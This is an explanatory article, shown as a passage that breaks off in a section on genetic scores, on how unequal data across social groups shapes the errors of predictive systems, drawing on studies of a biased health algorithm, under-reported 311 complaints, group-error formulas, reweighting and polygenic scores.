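# Unequal data across social groups: which predictive systems get built and whom they serve

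## What it means for data to be unequal across groups

A predictive system is software that uses patterns in past records to estimate an unknown fact or future event about a person or case. Lenders use such systems to predict who will repay a loan, hospitals to identify patients who will need a lot of care, and city agencies to decide which complaints to inspect first. The records describe some social groups far more fully or usefully than others. People usually call this "biased data", but the phrase covers several problems, and fixing one can leave another unchanged.

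Developers build a predictive system from a table in which each row records one person or case. Most columns hold features, which are facts available at the moment of prediction, such as an applicant's income and debts. One column holds the label, the recorded outcome that the model should predict, such as whether the person repaid a loan. Training searches for a mathematical function, the model, whose outputs come as close as possible to the labels, usually on average over all the training rows. Developers hold back other rows as test data and compare the model's predictions for them with the recorded outcomes. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, illustrate this with a loan model. Of 1,000 past applicants, the team uses 600 for training, 100 to choose between versions of the model, and 300 for the final test. The lender then applies the model to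 new applicants, who may not resemble the original 1,000, and approves everyone who scores above a chosen cutoff.

People enter datasets by doing something that leaves a record, and most records are kept for some purpose other than prediction. Insurers keep claims because they have to pay bills, so their files include people who buy medical care but not those who stay home with the same illness. Image collections contain photos that camera owners put on the web and researchers' software copied. Police, courts and city offices record the people they deal with. Some datasets rely on volunteers, who are not a random sample of the population. One example is UK Biobank, a British research database of health, demographic and genetic information. Spending and browsing records tend to cover better-off people, while police and welfare records tend to cover the poor, sometimes in far more detail than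 they want.

### Four ways for data to be unequal

Coverage is how many members of a group appear in the data. ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million pictures heavily used in computer-vision research, is meant to represent natural images in general. According to Suresh and Guttag, about 45% of its pictures come from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India, and a model trained on it was markedly worse at recognising subjects such as bridegrooms when the pictures came from Pakistan or India.

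Depth is how much the data contain about each person included. A lender's database might list every adult in a city but contain twenty years of payments for one person and a single phone contract for another. Lenders call the second record a thin file. Adding more people with short records increases coverage but does not lengthen anyone's record.

A group can have plenty of long records and still have bad labels. Often the label is a proxy, a recorded outcome that stands in for the one that matters. Suresh and Guttag illustrate the problem with two hypothetical colleagues. One builds a model to detect heart attacks, notices that it misses more of them in women, and improves it by adding records of women who had heart attacks. The other trains a model to rate job applicants from their CVs, using scores that human assessors gave to earlier applicants. The model rates women poorly, and adding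 many more women to the data changes nothing, because the assessors marked women down and the added scores have the same bias.

Other labels are missing rather than wrong. A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, and a doctor learns whether a patient has a disease only if somebody runs the test. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. A bail risk score is supposed to predict what a defendant would do if released before trial, but nobody can observe this for defendants whom a judge detains. The literature survey in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) found the same problem in child welfare, hiring, financial auditing, content moderation and wildlife conservation.

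The damage is easy to underrate, so some invented numbers may help. A clinic tests 200 of 1,000 people, and 20 test positive. If none of the other 800 has the disease, the true rate is 2%. If all of them have it, the rate is 82%. No amount of computation on the 200 narrows that range. It is tempting to assume that untested people run the same risk as tested people with the same features, but Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2023), in *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing*, explain why that fails. Doctors choose whom to test partly on things they notice and never write down, such as how much pain a patient seems to be in. With X for the recorded features, Y for the disease and T for whether a test took place,

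P(Y = 1 | X, T = 1) ≠ P(Y = 1 | X, T = 0).

Outside knowledge can narrow the range. If public health surveys put the disease at 5% of the population, then 50 of the 1,000 have it, 30 of those are among the untested, and the untested run a risk of just under 4%. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson build a constraint of this kind into their model. They also require that at least one recorded feature, such as a patient's height in the case of cancer, has no influence on who gets tested once risk is accounted for. Selective labels make data unequal across groups when the groups have unequal access to the test. A group that rarely sees a doctor has fewer known outcomes, and those come only from the members who did see one.

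The fourth inequality is in how well the test data cover each group, and it can hide the other three. Dark-skinned women make up 7.4% of the pictures in one common face benchmark (a shared test set on which developers compare their models) and 4.4% in another, according to Suresh and Guttag. Suppose a model misclassifies 30% of the pictures of dark-skinned women and 1% of the rest. Its overall error on the second benchmark is 0.044 × 30% + 0.956 × 1%, or about 2.3%, which looks fine. Reporting errors separately for each group would expose the failure, provided the test set includes enough members of the group to give a reliable estimate.

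Missing labels cause the same harm at this stage. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) covers neurological patients whose treatment determines whether anyone observes a recovery. Testing only on patients with known outcomes gives skewed results, because earlier decisions determined which patients those were. The paper proposes running the ordinary test on those patients and using experts' guesses about what would have happened to the rest. These guesses are weaker evidence, but they may be the only evidence available for those patients.

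### Share and number

Coverage can also mean either a group's share of the data or its absolute number of examples. Suresh and Guttag imagine a medical data set of adults aged 18 to 40 in which 5% are pregnant. They say a model will probably be less reliable for the pregnant group because it has less data to learn from. That's true of a small data set, since 5% of 1,000 records is only 50 people. In 10 million records, the same 5% is 500,000 people, which may be plenty for learning what is medically particular about pregnancy.

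A group's share of the data can still matter, however many people it includes. Training usually minimises average error, so when one model has to compromise between two groups, a group with 5% of the rows gets 5% of the weight in that average. Doubling the whole data set gives a small group twice as many records but leaves its share unchanged, while discarding majority records raises its share without adding any information about its members.

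Large absolute numbers can also be misleading. About one percent of the pictures in ImageNet come from China. That is 12,000 pictures, but only about a dozen for each of the thousand object categories in the standard version of the collection.

### A health algorithm with plenty of data and the wrong label

American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive and limited, so the organisers use commercial software to rank patients by predicted need. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained one such system's scores, its inputs, the label it was trained to predict, and data on the patients' later health, which outsiders rarely get. Their main sample held 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified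 as White, all in primary care at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically marked for enrolment.

At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Measurements of blood pressure, blood sugar, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, across the range of scores, so differences in how doctors code diagnoses are unlikely to explain the gap. The gap arose because the software's label was the next year's medical spending, used as a stand-in for medical need, and Black patients generated $1,801 less spending a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles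 to care, including transport, jobs and child care, and to Black patients' lower trust in doctors and worse treatment by them.

There was no obvious shortage of data on Black patients in this case. They made up about 12% of the sample, and they had fewer outpatient visits than White patients but more emergency visits and more days in hospital. Because they were sicker, their average spending was also higher ($8,442 against $7,540). The software predicted their spending about as well as anyone's. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. These averages could still hide errors for individual patients caused by a coverage problem, but such a problem would not explain the gap in health. A developer who checked the spending predictions separately by race would have passed the system, even with enough Black patients in the test data, because spending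 was the wrong outcome to test.

Changing the label reduced the bias without adding any patients, which confirms that the bias came from the label. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same kind of records and changed only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk 3% when the label was total spending, 21.0% when it was avoidable spending (emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it was active chronic conditions. The health-based model was modestly worse at finding high spenders. The patients it ranked highest accounted for 12.1% of all spending, against 16.5% for the spending-based model. The software's maker repeated the main analysis in its own data on 3,695,943 patients and found the same bias. A new label that combined health with cost then cut the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients, at equal scores, by 84%, from 48,772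 to 7,758.

The estimate in the paper's abstract, that fixing the problem would raise the Black share of patients who get extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, deserves a little more caution. It comes from a simulation that swaps healthier White patients above the cutoff for sicker Black patients below it until the two groups are equally ill at the cutoff. The simulation uses illnesses that doctors recorded later, which aren't available to a working model in advance. This is presumably why the best trained model reached 26.7%. A count of chronic conditions is also only a proxy for need. Suresh and Guttag note that doctors miss or misdiagnose some conditions more often in some groups, so a label based on diagnoses may still understate need among the people who get the least care.

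### Complaint lines, where silence looks like good news

New Yorkers report fallen trees, rats, potholes and cold radiators to 311, the city's non-emergency line, which receives more than 3 million reports a year. The raw counts don't show whether a neighbourhood with few reports has few problems or has residents who don't call.

Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, prove that first reports alone can never separate the two explanations, and then find a way round the problem through duplicates. Their model assumes that once something has gone wrong, calls about it arrive independently and at a steady rate. Take a neighbourhood where a fallen branch draws 0.7 calls on average before a crew clears it. The chance of no call at all is e^−0.7, about one half, so twenty fallen branches show up in the city's records as ten.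 In a second neighbourhood each branch draws three calls on average, only 5% go unreported, and eleven branches also show up as about ten. The city has ten known branches in each place. But the first ten come with some 14 calls and the second ten with some 33, and that difference reveals how readily people report. In practice Liu and colleagues start a clock at the first report of each incident and count the repeats until an inspection, a repair or a fixed time limit. In the simplest version the estimated reporting rate is

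λ = (total repeat reports) ÷ (total time on the clock),

and the average delay before anybody reports an incident is 1/λ.

They applied a fuller version, which adjusted for each incident's type and danger, to more than 100,000 reports about street trees in New York and over 900,000 reports in Chicago. Some neighbourhoods reported three times as fast as others. The estimated delay for a hazardous tree in poor condition was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 in Queens. For roots damaging a sewer or pavement, it was 111 days in Manhattan and 221 in Queens. Places with higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents tended to report faster. But places with a larger Hispanic share of residents also tended to report faster, the poverty rate had no clear association with reporting speed, and several of the demographic associations were different in Chicago. Given these exceptions, the idea that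 poor areas under-report is only a fair first guess about a city.

The kind of inequality depends on what each row of the data represents. If each row is an incident, unreported incidents are missing rows, and the problem is coverage. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 9.6 million New York reports from 2021 to 2023 to record whether anyone reported each of 139 types of complaint in each of 2,292 census tracts during each of 157 weeks. All of the table's cells, about 50 million, are filled, so coverage is complete. But a tract with no report gets a zero even if an incident occurred, so the error is in the label. This is arguably more dangerous than a missing row, because a false zero is easily mistaken for a real measurement.

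To test how closely reports track real conditions, the same study used about a million government inspections, excluding those prompted by complaints. A model trained only on reports produced estimates that had a correlation of 0.10 with the inspectors' ratings, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. A model trained on both reports and inspections reached 0.53. But the reports-only model was better at predicting future reports, at 0.54 compared with 0.24 for the combined model. A city that followed the normal procedure of testing both models on held-back reports would therefore choose the reports-only model, even though its estimates barely correlate with the inspectors' ratings.

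Some of New York's inspections follow a schedule, so they could be used to check for problems that nobody had reported. But Boxer, Hong and colleagues, in *Estimating Reporting Bias in 311 Complaint Data*, which concerns heating and hot water, note that most building inspections in the city happen in response to complaints. If a building's tenants don't complain, there is neither a report nor an inspection, and so no data to show whether the building has problems. This skew also affects the software that sorts the complaints. Aldridge, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling the Queue*, describe complaint volume as the main signal in current sorting, but found that recurring complaints and neighbourhood statistics predicted real violations better.

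### Where the four fit in a longer list of harms

Suresh and Guttag's framework covers more than unequal data. It spans the process from collecting records to using the model and lists seven points where harm can arise.

| Source of harm | What goes wrong | Nearest inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The world is unequal, and accurate data reproduce it | None |
| Representation bias | The sample contains too little of some group | Coverage |
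| Measurement bias | Recorded features or labels stand in badly for the real thing | Label quality |
| Aggregation bias | One model serves groups for whom the same feature means different things | None |
| Learning bias | A choice made in training widens the gaps between groups | None, though it makes poor coverage worse |
| Evaluation bias | The test data or the chosen measure conceals failures | Coverage in the test data |
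| Deployment bias | People use the output for something it was not built for | None |

Four of the seven kinds of bias are not about the availability of data. Historical bias can come from an accurate record. Software that learns word associations from the record of a sexist decade will link "nurse" with women, and a fuller record would not change that. Researchers found aggregation bias when they studied the Twitter posts of gang-involved young people in Chicago. General-purpose language tools did not capture what particular emojis and hashtags meant locally, and some lines that might read as aggression elsewhere were lyrics by a local rapper. Learning bias can come from well-meant technical choices. For example, training methods that protect privacy limit how much any unusual record can influence the model, which reduces accuracy for groups with few records. Deployment bias occurred when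 courts used scores meant to predict future crime to help decide the length of a sentence.

Measurement bias is a borderline case of unequal data. In the Obermeyer study, the hospital already had a better label in its own files, so the problem was the choice of label. Availability mattered little, except that insurance claims already contain spending data. For the complaint line, a better label is scarce because someone has to inspect the street to get it.

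The two lists don't match exactly in other places either. The framework has no separate category for depth, and Suresh and Guttag put one kind of selective label (records that exist only for patients sick enough to be brought in for screening) under representation. Their formal notation is more useful here. It describes the making of a data set as a set of functions. The function *s* draws a sample from the population, while *r* and *t* turn people's real characteristics and real outcomes into recorded features and labels. Gathering more records of the same kind changes *s* but not *r* or *t*, which is why extra data fixed the heart-attack model but didn't help the hiring model.

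All of this describes systems that already exist. The usual measure of how well such a system works for a group is group error, a model's average error on members of that group. Group error does not measure whether anyone builds systems for that group's problems in the first place. Suresh and Guttag remark that developers often use an existing data set rather than collect a new one. The available data sets therefore partly determine which problems get attention. They also affect what research on 311 can study. In the New York study, inspection ratings existed for five of the 139 complaint types. The method based on duplicate reports suits fallen trees and potholes, which many strangers walk past, but Liu and colleagues say that it does not easily handle bed bugs inside an apartment.

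## How the number of examples from a group affects errors for that group

When one model has to serve several groups, its trade-offs tend to favor the larger groups, and the data contain few examples of anything specific to the smaller ones.

### Why a shared model leans towards the larger group

The average error over a population is a weighted sum of the group errors. If γ_A is group A's share of the population and γ_B is group B's,

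average error = γ_A · error_A + γ_B · error_B.

Training minimises a sum of the same form, with each group's share of the training data as its weight. Developers usually train a model by making many small adjustments, each in the direction that reduces the average error fastest. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, show that each group's influence on that direction is proportional to its share of the training data.

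Suppose that after a certain operation, patients under 70 stay in hospital for four days and older patients stay for fourteen. Suppose also that 90% of patients are under 70 and that the software doesn't have their ages, so it has to predict the same stay for everyone. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is the overall mean, five days, which is one day too long for the younger patients and nine days too short for the older ones. Adding a million records in the same proportions wouldn't change the prediction. If half the training records came from older patients, the prediction would be nine days, which is wrong by five days for everyone.

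Near the best compromise, a small change in the prediction can barely affect the average error while changing each group's error much more. Raising the prediction from 5 to 5.1 days moves the average squared error only from 9 to 9.01, but it cuts the older patients' error from 81 to 79.2 and raises the younger patients' from 1 to 1.21. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) proves a general version of this for linear models. If the estimated model is slightly off the best compromise, the average error rises in proportion to the square of the mistake, which is tiny. Each group's error changes roughly in proportion to the mistake itself, and may rise for one group and fall for the other.

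The compromise can also involve language. Wang and colleagues study software that marks science tests taken by Californian school pupils. Only 3.76% of answers by English-language learners scored high, and these made up less than 1% of all answers. Nearly all the high-scoring answers in the training data therefore use other pupils' phrasing, and a model can learn to base marks partly on that phrasing. It then underrates learners who know the science but write differently.

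### A formula for group error

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, propose a simple model of how a group's error depends on the data:

error_g ≈ σ_g² · n_g^(−p) + τ_g² · n^(−q) + δ_g

Here n_g is the number of training records from group g, and n is the total from all groups. The first term is the error that only the group's own records can reduce. Its size depends on σ_g², and the exponent p sets how fast it shrinks as those records are added. At p = 0.5, quadrupling the group's records halves the term. Records from any group reduce the middle term. The last term, δ_g, is the error that remains no matter how much data the developer collects.

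If a developer trains a separate model for each group, other groups' records are no help, and τ is zero. If group membership makes no difference to the prediction, σ is zero and only the total matters. Rolf and colleagues also work out a case in between, a linear model in which the groups share every coefficient except a starting level. Applied to wages, this would mean that a year of schooling adds the same amount in both groups but one group starts from lower pay. Everyone's records help to estimate the value of schooling, while only a group's own records reveal where it starts. With d features and random variation s² in the outcome, the expected squared error for group g is

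s² · (1 + 1/n_g + a term of order d/n),

which has the same three parts as the general formula.

### The best split of 10,000 records

Suppose a developer can afford 10,000 records and one group is 10% of the population. Let σ² = 1, p = 0.5, τ = 0 and δ = 0.02 for both groups. Sampling in proportion to the population yields 1,000 records from the small group and 9,000 from the large one:

small group: 1/√1,000 + 0.02 ≈ 5.2%

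large group: 1/√9,000 + 0.02 ≈ 3.1%

The average is 3.26%, which hides most of the small group's trouble. Researchers call this combination of a low average and a high error for a small group representation disparity. (The example covers one round of training; the gap may change if badly served people leave before the next.)

At this split, one more record from the small group would cut that group's error 27 times as much as one more record from the large group would cut the large group's. The small group counts for only a ninth as much in the average, so its extra record is still worth three times as much to the average. The developer should therefore shift records towards the small group until the two gains are equal. For any number of groups, Rolf and colleagues show that this happens when group g's allocation, meaning its share of the training set, is

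α_g = (γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)) ÷ (the sum of the same expression over all groups).

In the example, the small group gets 0.1^(2/3) ÷ (0.1^(2/3) + 0.9^(2/3)), or about 19% of the data. Its error falls to 4.3%, and the large group's error rises from 3.05% to 3.11%.

The calculation shows that a developer who cares only about average error should still over-represent a group that makes up a tenth of the population. Errors for that group hardly affect the average, but the majority already has so many records that adding more reduces its error very little. Over-representing the small group lowers average error only slightly, from 3.26% to 3.23%. It may be more useful to know that, by the same formula, the small group could supply up to 31% of the records before average error became worse than under proportional sampling. At 31%, the group's own error would be 3.8%.

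The result assumes that σ and p are the same for both groups, but it can still hold if σ differs. In this example, the small group's best allocation would fall to 10% only if its σ² were as low as a third of the large group's. A difference in p is a bigger problem, because the formula no longer holds and the best split depends on the size of the data set. The calculation also assumes that every record costs the same to collect, although members of a small group may be harder to find.

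The case for oversampling a small group also assumes that the group has patterns of its own and that the model can learn them, so it is strongest where groups differ. Fallah and colleagues study a linear model with the same coefficients for everybody, which they say is how lenders commonly interpret American credit law. If the groups are similar and the developer weights them by population, their sampling rule gives a group that makes up 10% of the population about 10% of the records, because no part of the model serves that group alone. If the developer must also estimate how the features are distributed in each group, the rule moves towards equal numbers of records from each group as the groups' ideal models diverge.

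### What happened on five data sets

Rolf and colleagues tested these ideas by keeping the size of a training set fixed and varying one group's share of it from 0% to 100%. Only some of the groups they studied were social groups.

| Data set | Task | Groups | Fitted p for each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-4 (small photographs) | Does the subject travel by air or land? | Animals, vehicles | 0.47, 0.54 |
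| ISIC (skin images) | Is the lesion malignant? | Patients 55 and over, under 55 | 0.20, 0.13 |
| Goodreads (book reviews) | What rating did the reviewer give? | History, fantasy | 0.07, 0.02 |
| Mooc (online courses) | Did the student earn a certificate? | Less educated, more educated | 0.14, 0.07 |
| Adult (1994 US census) | Is income above $50,000? | Women, men | 0.02, 0.21 |

Average error rose sharply on the photographs when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training set, and on the skin images when patients aged 55 and over made up less than 20%. The other three data sets showed no comparable sharp rise. Across the middle range, average error changed little on any of the five data sets, but the errors for separate groups could change considerably, much as in the hospital example.

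The photographs behaved most like the worked example. Their exponents are close to 0.5 and the fitted τ is nearly zero, so pictures of vehicles barely improved accuracy on animals. For the reviews, courses and census records, the total amount of data mattered more than for the photographs, and a group's own share mattered less. With an exponent of 0.02, doubling a group's records shrinks the first term of the formula by little more than 1%. The exponents also differ between groups, by a factor of ten in the census data, which violates the best-split formula's assumption that they are equal.

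These fitted values are unreliable. The estimated floor δ was zero for fantasy reviews, with a standard deviation of 0.72, and 0.41 for history reviews. Very different combinations of parameters can produce almost the same curve over the range of the data but different curves outside it. Rolf and colleagues encountered this problem when they used small pilot samples of 2,500 reviews per genre to plan a larger collection. They used the fitted formula to find the mix that would minimise the error of the worse-served genre. For a new sample of 5,000 reviews, the recommended share for one genre ranged from 0.02% to 4% across ten pilots. For 40,000 reviews, it ranged from 0.002% to 82%. On average, the recommended mixes still did better for the worse-served genre than proportional or equal sampling, without raising the overall error, but a developer has only one pilot and can't average over ten.

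The skin images also showed that extra data can make a model worse, which the formula implies cannot happen. ISIC pools several studies, and the largest, SONIC, supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, all of them benign. When Rolf and colleagues left SONIC out of the training data and tested on images from the other studies, the model's AUROC, which is the chance that it ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one, rose from 0.890 to 0.905.

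### Reweighting and worst-group training

A developer who can't collect new records can change how much the existing ones count. Importance weighting multiplies each record's contribution to the training error by its group's share of the population divided by the group's share of the training data. If a group is 10% of the population but supplies 100 of 10,000 records, each of those records counts ten times. The model's compromise between groups then reflects their population shares on average, but the model is still trained on only 100 members of the group, and anything unusual about them also counts ten times. Rolf and colleagues prove that, unless the weights match the spread of each group's losses, a different mix of records would pursue the same objective with less random error.

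Worst-group training, technically called group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the error of whichever group currently has the highest error, so the weight on each group shifts as the groups' errors change. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) compares it with ordinary training and with fixed weights. On MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the model has to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, fixed weights gave lower accuracy than ordinary training, both on average and for the worst-served group. This was apparently because they overemphasised a rare group at the expense of the rest.

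In Rolf and colleagues' experiments, weighting and worst-group training helped most when one group had almost no data, and helped less as the allocation of data between groups approached the best one. Neither method helped as much as a well-allocated training set. Worst-group training did better than weighting on the two image tasks, and in some cases it also lowered the average error. Weighting had little effect on the course and census data and made the book-review predictions worse.

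This happens partly because large neural networks can fit every training record almost exactly, so multiplying a record's remaining error by ten changes very little. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) argues that a broad family of reweighting methods need not beat ordinary training. Better weights do help somewhat. *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts* (2024) reports that tuned weights raised accuracy for the worst-served group by about two to four percentage points over the usual weights on Waterbirds, a standard test with photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds.

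A more basic limit is the information in the minority's records. Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, ask how well any method could do in the worst case when the test gives both groups equal weight. If the groups are two outcomes, such as sick and healthy, the avoidable error can't be guaranteed to fall below

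1 ÷ (600 · n_min^(1/3)),

where n_min is the number of records from the rarer group. The size of the larger group doesn't appear in the bound, so unlimited majority data would not lower it. For groups of people who differ in their features, a bound with the same exponent holds when the groups overlap little. If they overlap heavily, records from one can stand in for records from the other. This is a statement about the hardest possible cases, and a method that exploits some known structure in the data can do better.

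The bound helps explain why the crude remedy of discarding majority records until the groups are equal in size works so well. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, this meant discarding 97% of the data, yet accuracy for the worst-served group was 85.6%, compared with 86.9% for the best method Chatterji and colleagues list. The difference was between one and four points on most of their benchmarks. On MultiNLI, however, accuracy was 68.9% compared with 78.0%, so the discarded records can be useful. In their own image experiment, adding minority examples raised accuracy greatly, while adding majority examples barely helped.

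Reweighting can also hurt the group it seems meant to protect. One popular version sets weights so that group and outcome look unrelated in the training data. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 3,000 simulated data sets with accurate labels. In one setting, a group with 20% of the records had a disease rate of 13.5%, against 10% for everyone else. The method counted each sick member of the small group as only about 0.8 of a record, so the model learned a disease rate for the group that was too low. The share of the group's cases that the model missed rose by six percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. The gap in missed cases between the groups narrowed, but roughly three-quarters of that narrowing came from missing more cases in the small group. Overall accuracy hardly changed. If doctors had under-recorded the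 disease in the small group, the same method might have corrected part of the error, so the developer has to know why the recorded rates differ.

### Groups whose share makes no difference

All these methods are based on the assumption that accuracy for a group depends on its share of the data, which is sometimes false. The evidence from medical images is mixed. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks to recognise 14 chest diseases from X-rays. They varied the proportion of women while keeping the number of images and of disease cases constant. When one sex supplied only a quarter of the images, average performance on that sex was significantly worse than with balanced data. However, networks trained on balanced data performed about as well on each sex as networks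 trained on that sex alone.

*Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias for Chest X-ray* (2023) used the same public X-ray collection and a second one. In most cases, the models did not do better on the sex that supplied more training images, so the training mix was not the whole cause. For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), the models did better on men in the first collection whatever the mix, and better on women in the second. The two studies are compatible because a group can gain from having more of its own images and still have a higher error rate than the other group if its floor, δ, is higher.

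The effect also depends on the type of model. *Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging* (2022) examined the detection of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The sex mix of the training data had no significant effect on logistic regression, a simple linear method, but had some effect on a neural network, which was also less accurate overall.

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, looked for a general rule in chest X-rays, skin images and online comments. They first trained a model on a random part of each data set. They then retrained its last layer on samples of constant size, raising a group's share from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps, and fitted a straight line to the group's accuracy. Across the full range of shares, the fitted rise in accuracy was between 0 and 14 percentage points, depending on the group. It was close to zero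 for old and young X-ray patients. It was near the top of the range for skin images grouped by source, where accuracy on one source was almost 10% lower when the retraining sample contained none of its images.

Three factors commonly expected to predict which groups benefit from a larger share of the training data did not do so consistently: scarcity in the first round of training, low initial accuracy, and imbalanced outcomes. X-ray patients with support devices made up less than 20% of the initial data, but the model did no better on them when their share increased.

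Alloula and colleagues propose looking inside the model instead. A neural network converts each image or text into a long list of numbers, and its last layer makes the prediction from that list. If two groups' lists are intermingled, a rule learned from one group will work for the other. If they sit apart, the model needs examples from both. The measure of separation is the total variation distance, which is 0 when two groups are distributed identically and 1 when they don't overlap at all. Alloula and colleagues apply it among cases with the same label. If the distance is at most ε, and two versions of the model share everything but the last layer, then

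|difference in the group's accuracy| ≤ 2ε + |difference in overall accuracy|.

With ε = 0.03 and the overall accuracy unchanged, reallocating examples can change the group's accuracy by at most six percentage points. Groups that are far apart may be sensitive to their share of the examples, but the bound does not imply that they are.

A toy experiment illustrates the idea with a model that told odd from even handwritten digits, coloured red or green. The model's internal representations of digits above and below five were about twice as far apart as those of red and green digits, and its accuracy depended heavily on the mix of high and low digits but hardly at all on the mix of colours. In the real data sets, too, the separation between groups correlated with how sensitive accuracy was to their mix. Training a model to keep the groups closer together, in an attempt to show causation, cut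 the separation by about 13% and the slope from 0.01 to 0.00, a change too small to be strong evidence.

In Rolf and colleagues' formula, these insensitive groups have a σ near zero. But the low slopes come partly from the design of the experiment. The starting model had already learned from a random sample containing both groups, so a flat line shows only that the last round of training didn't require a group's data. When Alloula and colleagues retrained whole networks or trained new ones from scratch, the effects were up to ten times as strong, though separation still predicted where they would appear.

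Developers who adapt an existing large model may gain little from balancing their new data by sex or race. With two models pretrained on more than a million radiology images each, such balancing had little effect, while balancing by the view or type of X-ray raised accuracy by about three percentage points for the groups concerned. Alloula and colleagues warn that people could misuse such results to avoid paying for data on marginalised groups. Their comparisons also used coarse categories, such as white and non-white, which can hide a smaller group that does need its own data.

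### Which part of a gap more data can fix

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, offer a way to diagnose a gap before trying to close it. They split each group's error into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make from the recorded features. Bias, in this statistical sense, has nothing to do with prejudice. It is the error that arises because the model's typical prediction, over many possible training sets, differs from the best one. Variance is the error due to the accidents of the particular training set. The gap between groups 0 and 1 is then

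gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|.

For squared errors, the parts of the error add up to the total. Yes-or-no predictions need correction factors, because random variation can turn a wrong answer into a right one.

More records from a group reduce its variance, the first term in Rolf and colleagues' formula. They don't reduce noise, which requires recording something new about each person. If noise differs between groups, even a perfect model has unequal errors, and without such information the errors can be equalised only by making someone's predictions worse. Reducing bias requires a more flexible model. In the hospital example, the older patients' error is all bias, because the software can't give the two age groups different answers. Changing the mix of patients only moves that error from one group to the other, whereas a model that used age would remove it.

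Chen and colleagues tried the method on the same census data that Rolf and colleagues later used. The model missed 44.8% of the women who earned more than $50,000 and 38.8% of the men. Increasing the training records from 1,000 to 10,000 cut the gap in missed high earners by 40%, so a good part of it was due to variance. Their fitted curves suggest that a gap of about four points would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind. Much of the gap was among executives and managers, where the model missed 41.2% of the high-earning women and 15.7% of the men. One possible reason is that the recorded features explain managers' pay better for men. If so, recording managerial jobs in more detail would help women more than adding records with the same features.

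Group size was an even worse guide to accuracy in a model that predicted deaths among 25,879 intensive-care patients from their clinical notes. White patients made up 70.8% of the total, but Hispanic patients, at 3.4%, had the lowest error. Black patients had a much higher error than Hispanic patients despite a similar death rate, about 11% against 10%. By contrast, a model that predicted book ratings had a squared error of 0.358 for female authors and 0.224 for male authors, and it seemed that more reviews of books by the under-represented sex could remove this gap entirely.

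To test whether more data from a group would help, Chen and colleagues train the model on increasingly large samples and plot each group's error separately. If a group's error is still falling steeply, more records from that group are probably worth buying, but if it has flattened, the money is probably better spent on new features or a better model. The plot is much less reliable for predicting how far the error will eventually fall, since Rolf and colleagues' ten pilots produced widely differing recommendations.

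## Too few people from a group: genetic prediction and medical AI

In genetics, one group supplies most of the records, and much of what a model learns from them holds only partly for anyone else. The usual tool is the polygenic score, a prediction of a trait or disease risk that adds up the effects of many genetic variants, which are places in the genome where people differ. To estimate the effects, researchers run a genome-wide association study (GWAS). At each of up to several million variants, they count how many copies of one version each participant carries (0, 1 or 2) and measure how much the trait rises or falls, on average, with each extra copy. The score of person i is then

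score_i = β₁·G_i1 + β₂·G_i2 + … + β_M·G_iM,

where G_ij is the number of copies person i carries at variant j, and β_j is the estimated effect of one copy. If three variants change height by +0.3, −0.2 and +0.1 centimetres per copy, somebody with two, one and no copies scores +0.4 centimetres.

Finding effects this small requires enormous samples. The largest study of height covered 5.4 million people and found more than 12,000 variants. *Explicitly modeling genetic ancestry to improve polygenic prediction accuracy for height* (Wang, Sofer and colleagues, 2026) used that study's European results to pick variants for a score, which explained 37% of the variation in height among British people outside the training data. Height is among the traits that genetic scores predict best, but such a score could explain at most perhaps 40% to 50% of the variation, the share that common variants account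 for.

### Why a score travels badly

A GWAS seldom identifies the variant that affects the trait. Neighbouring stretches of DNA tend to be inherited together, so a variant with no effect of its own will also be associated with the trait if it is near an active one, and it serves as a tag for that variant. The correlation between neighbours, called linkage disequilibrium, differs between populations, so a variant that is a good tag in one population may be a poor one in another. Variants also differ in frequency between populations, and one that almost nobody carries explains little of a population's variation in the trait, however strongly it affects the few carriers.

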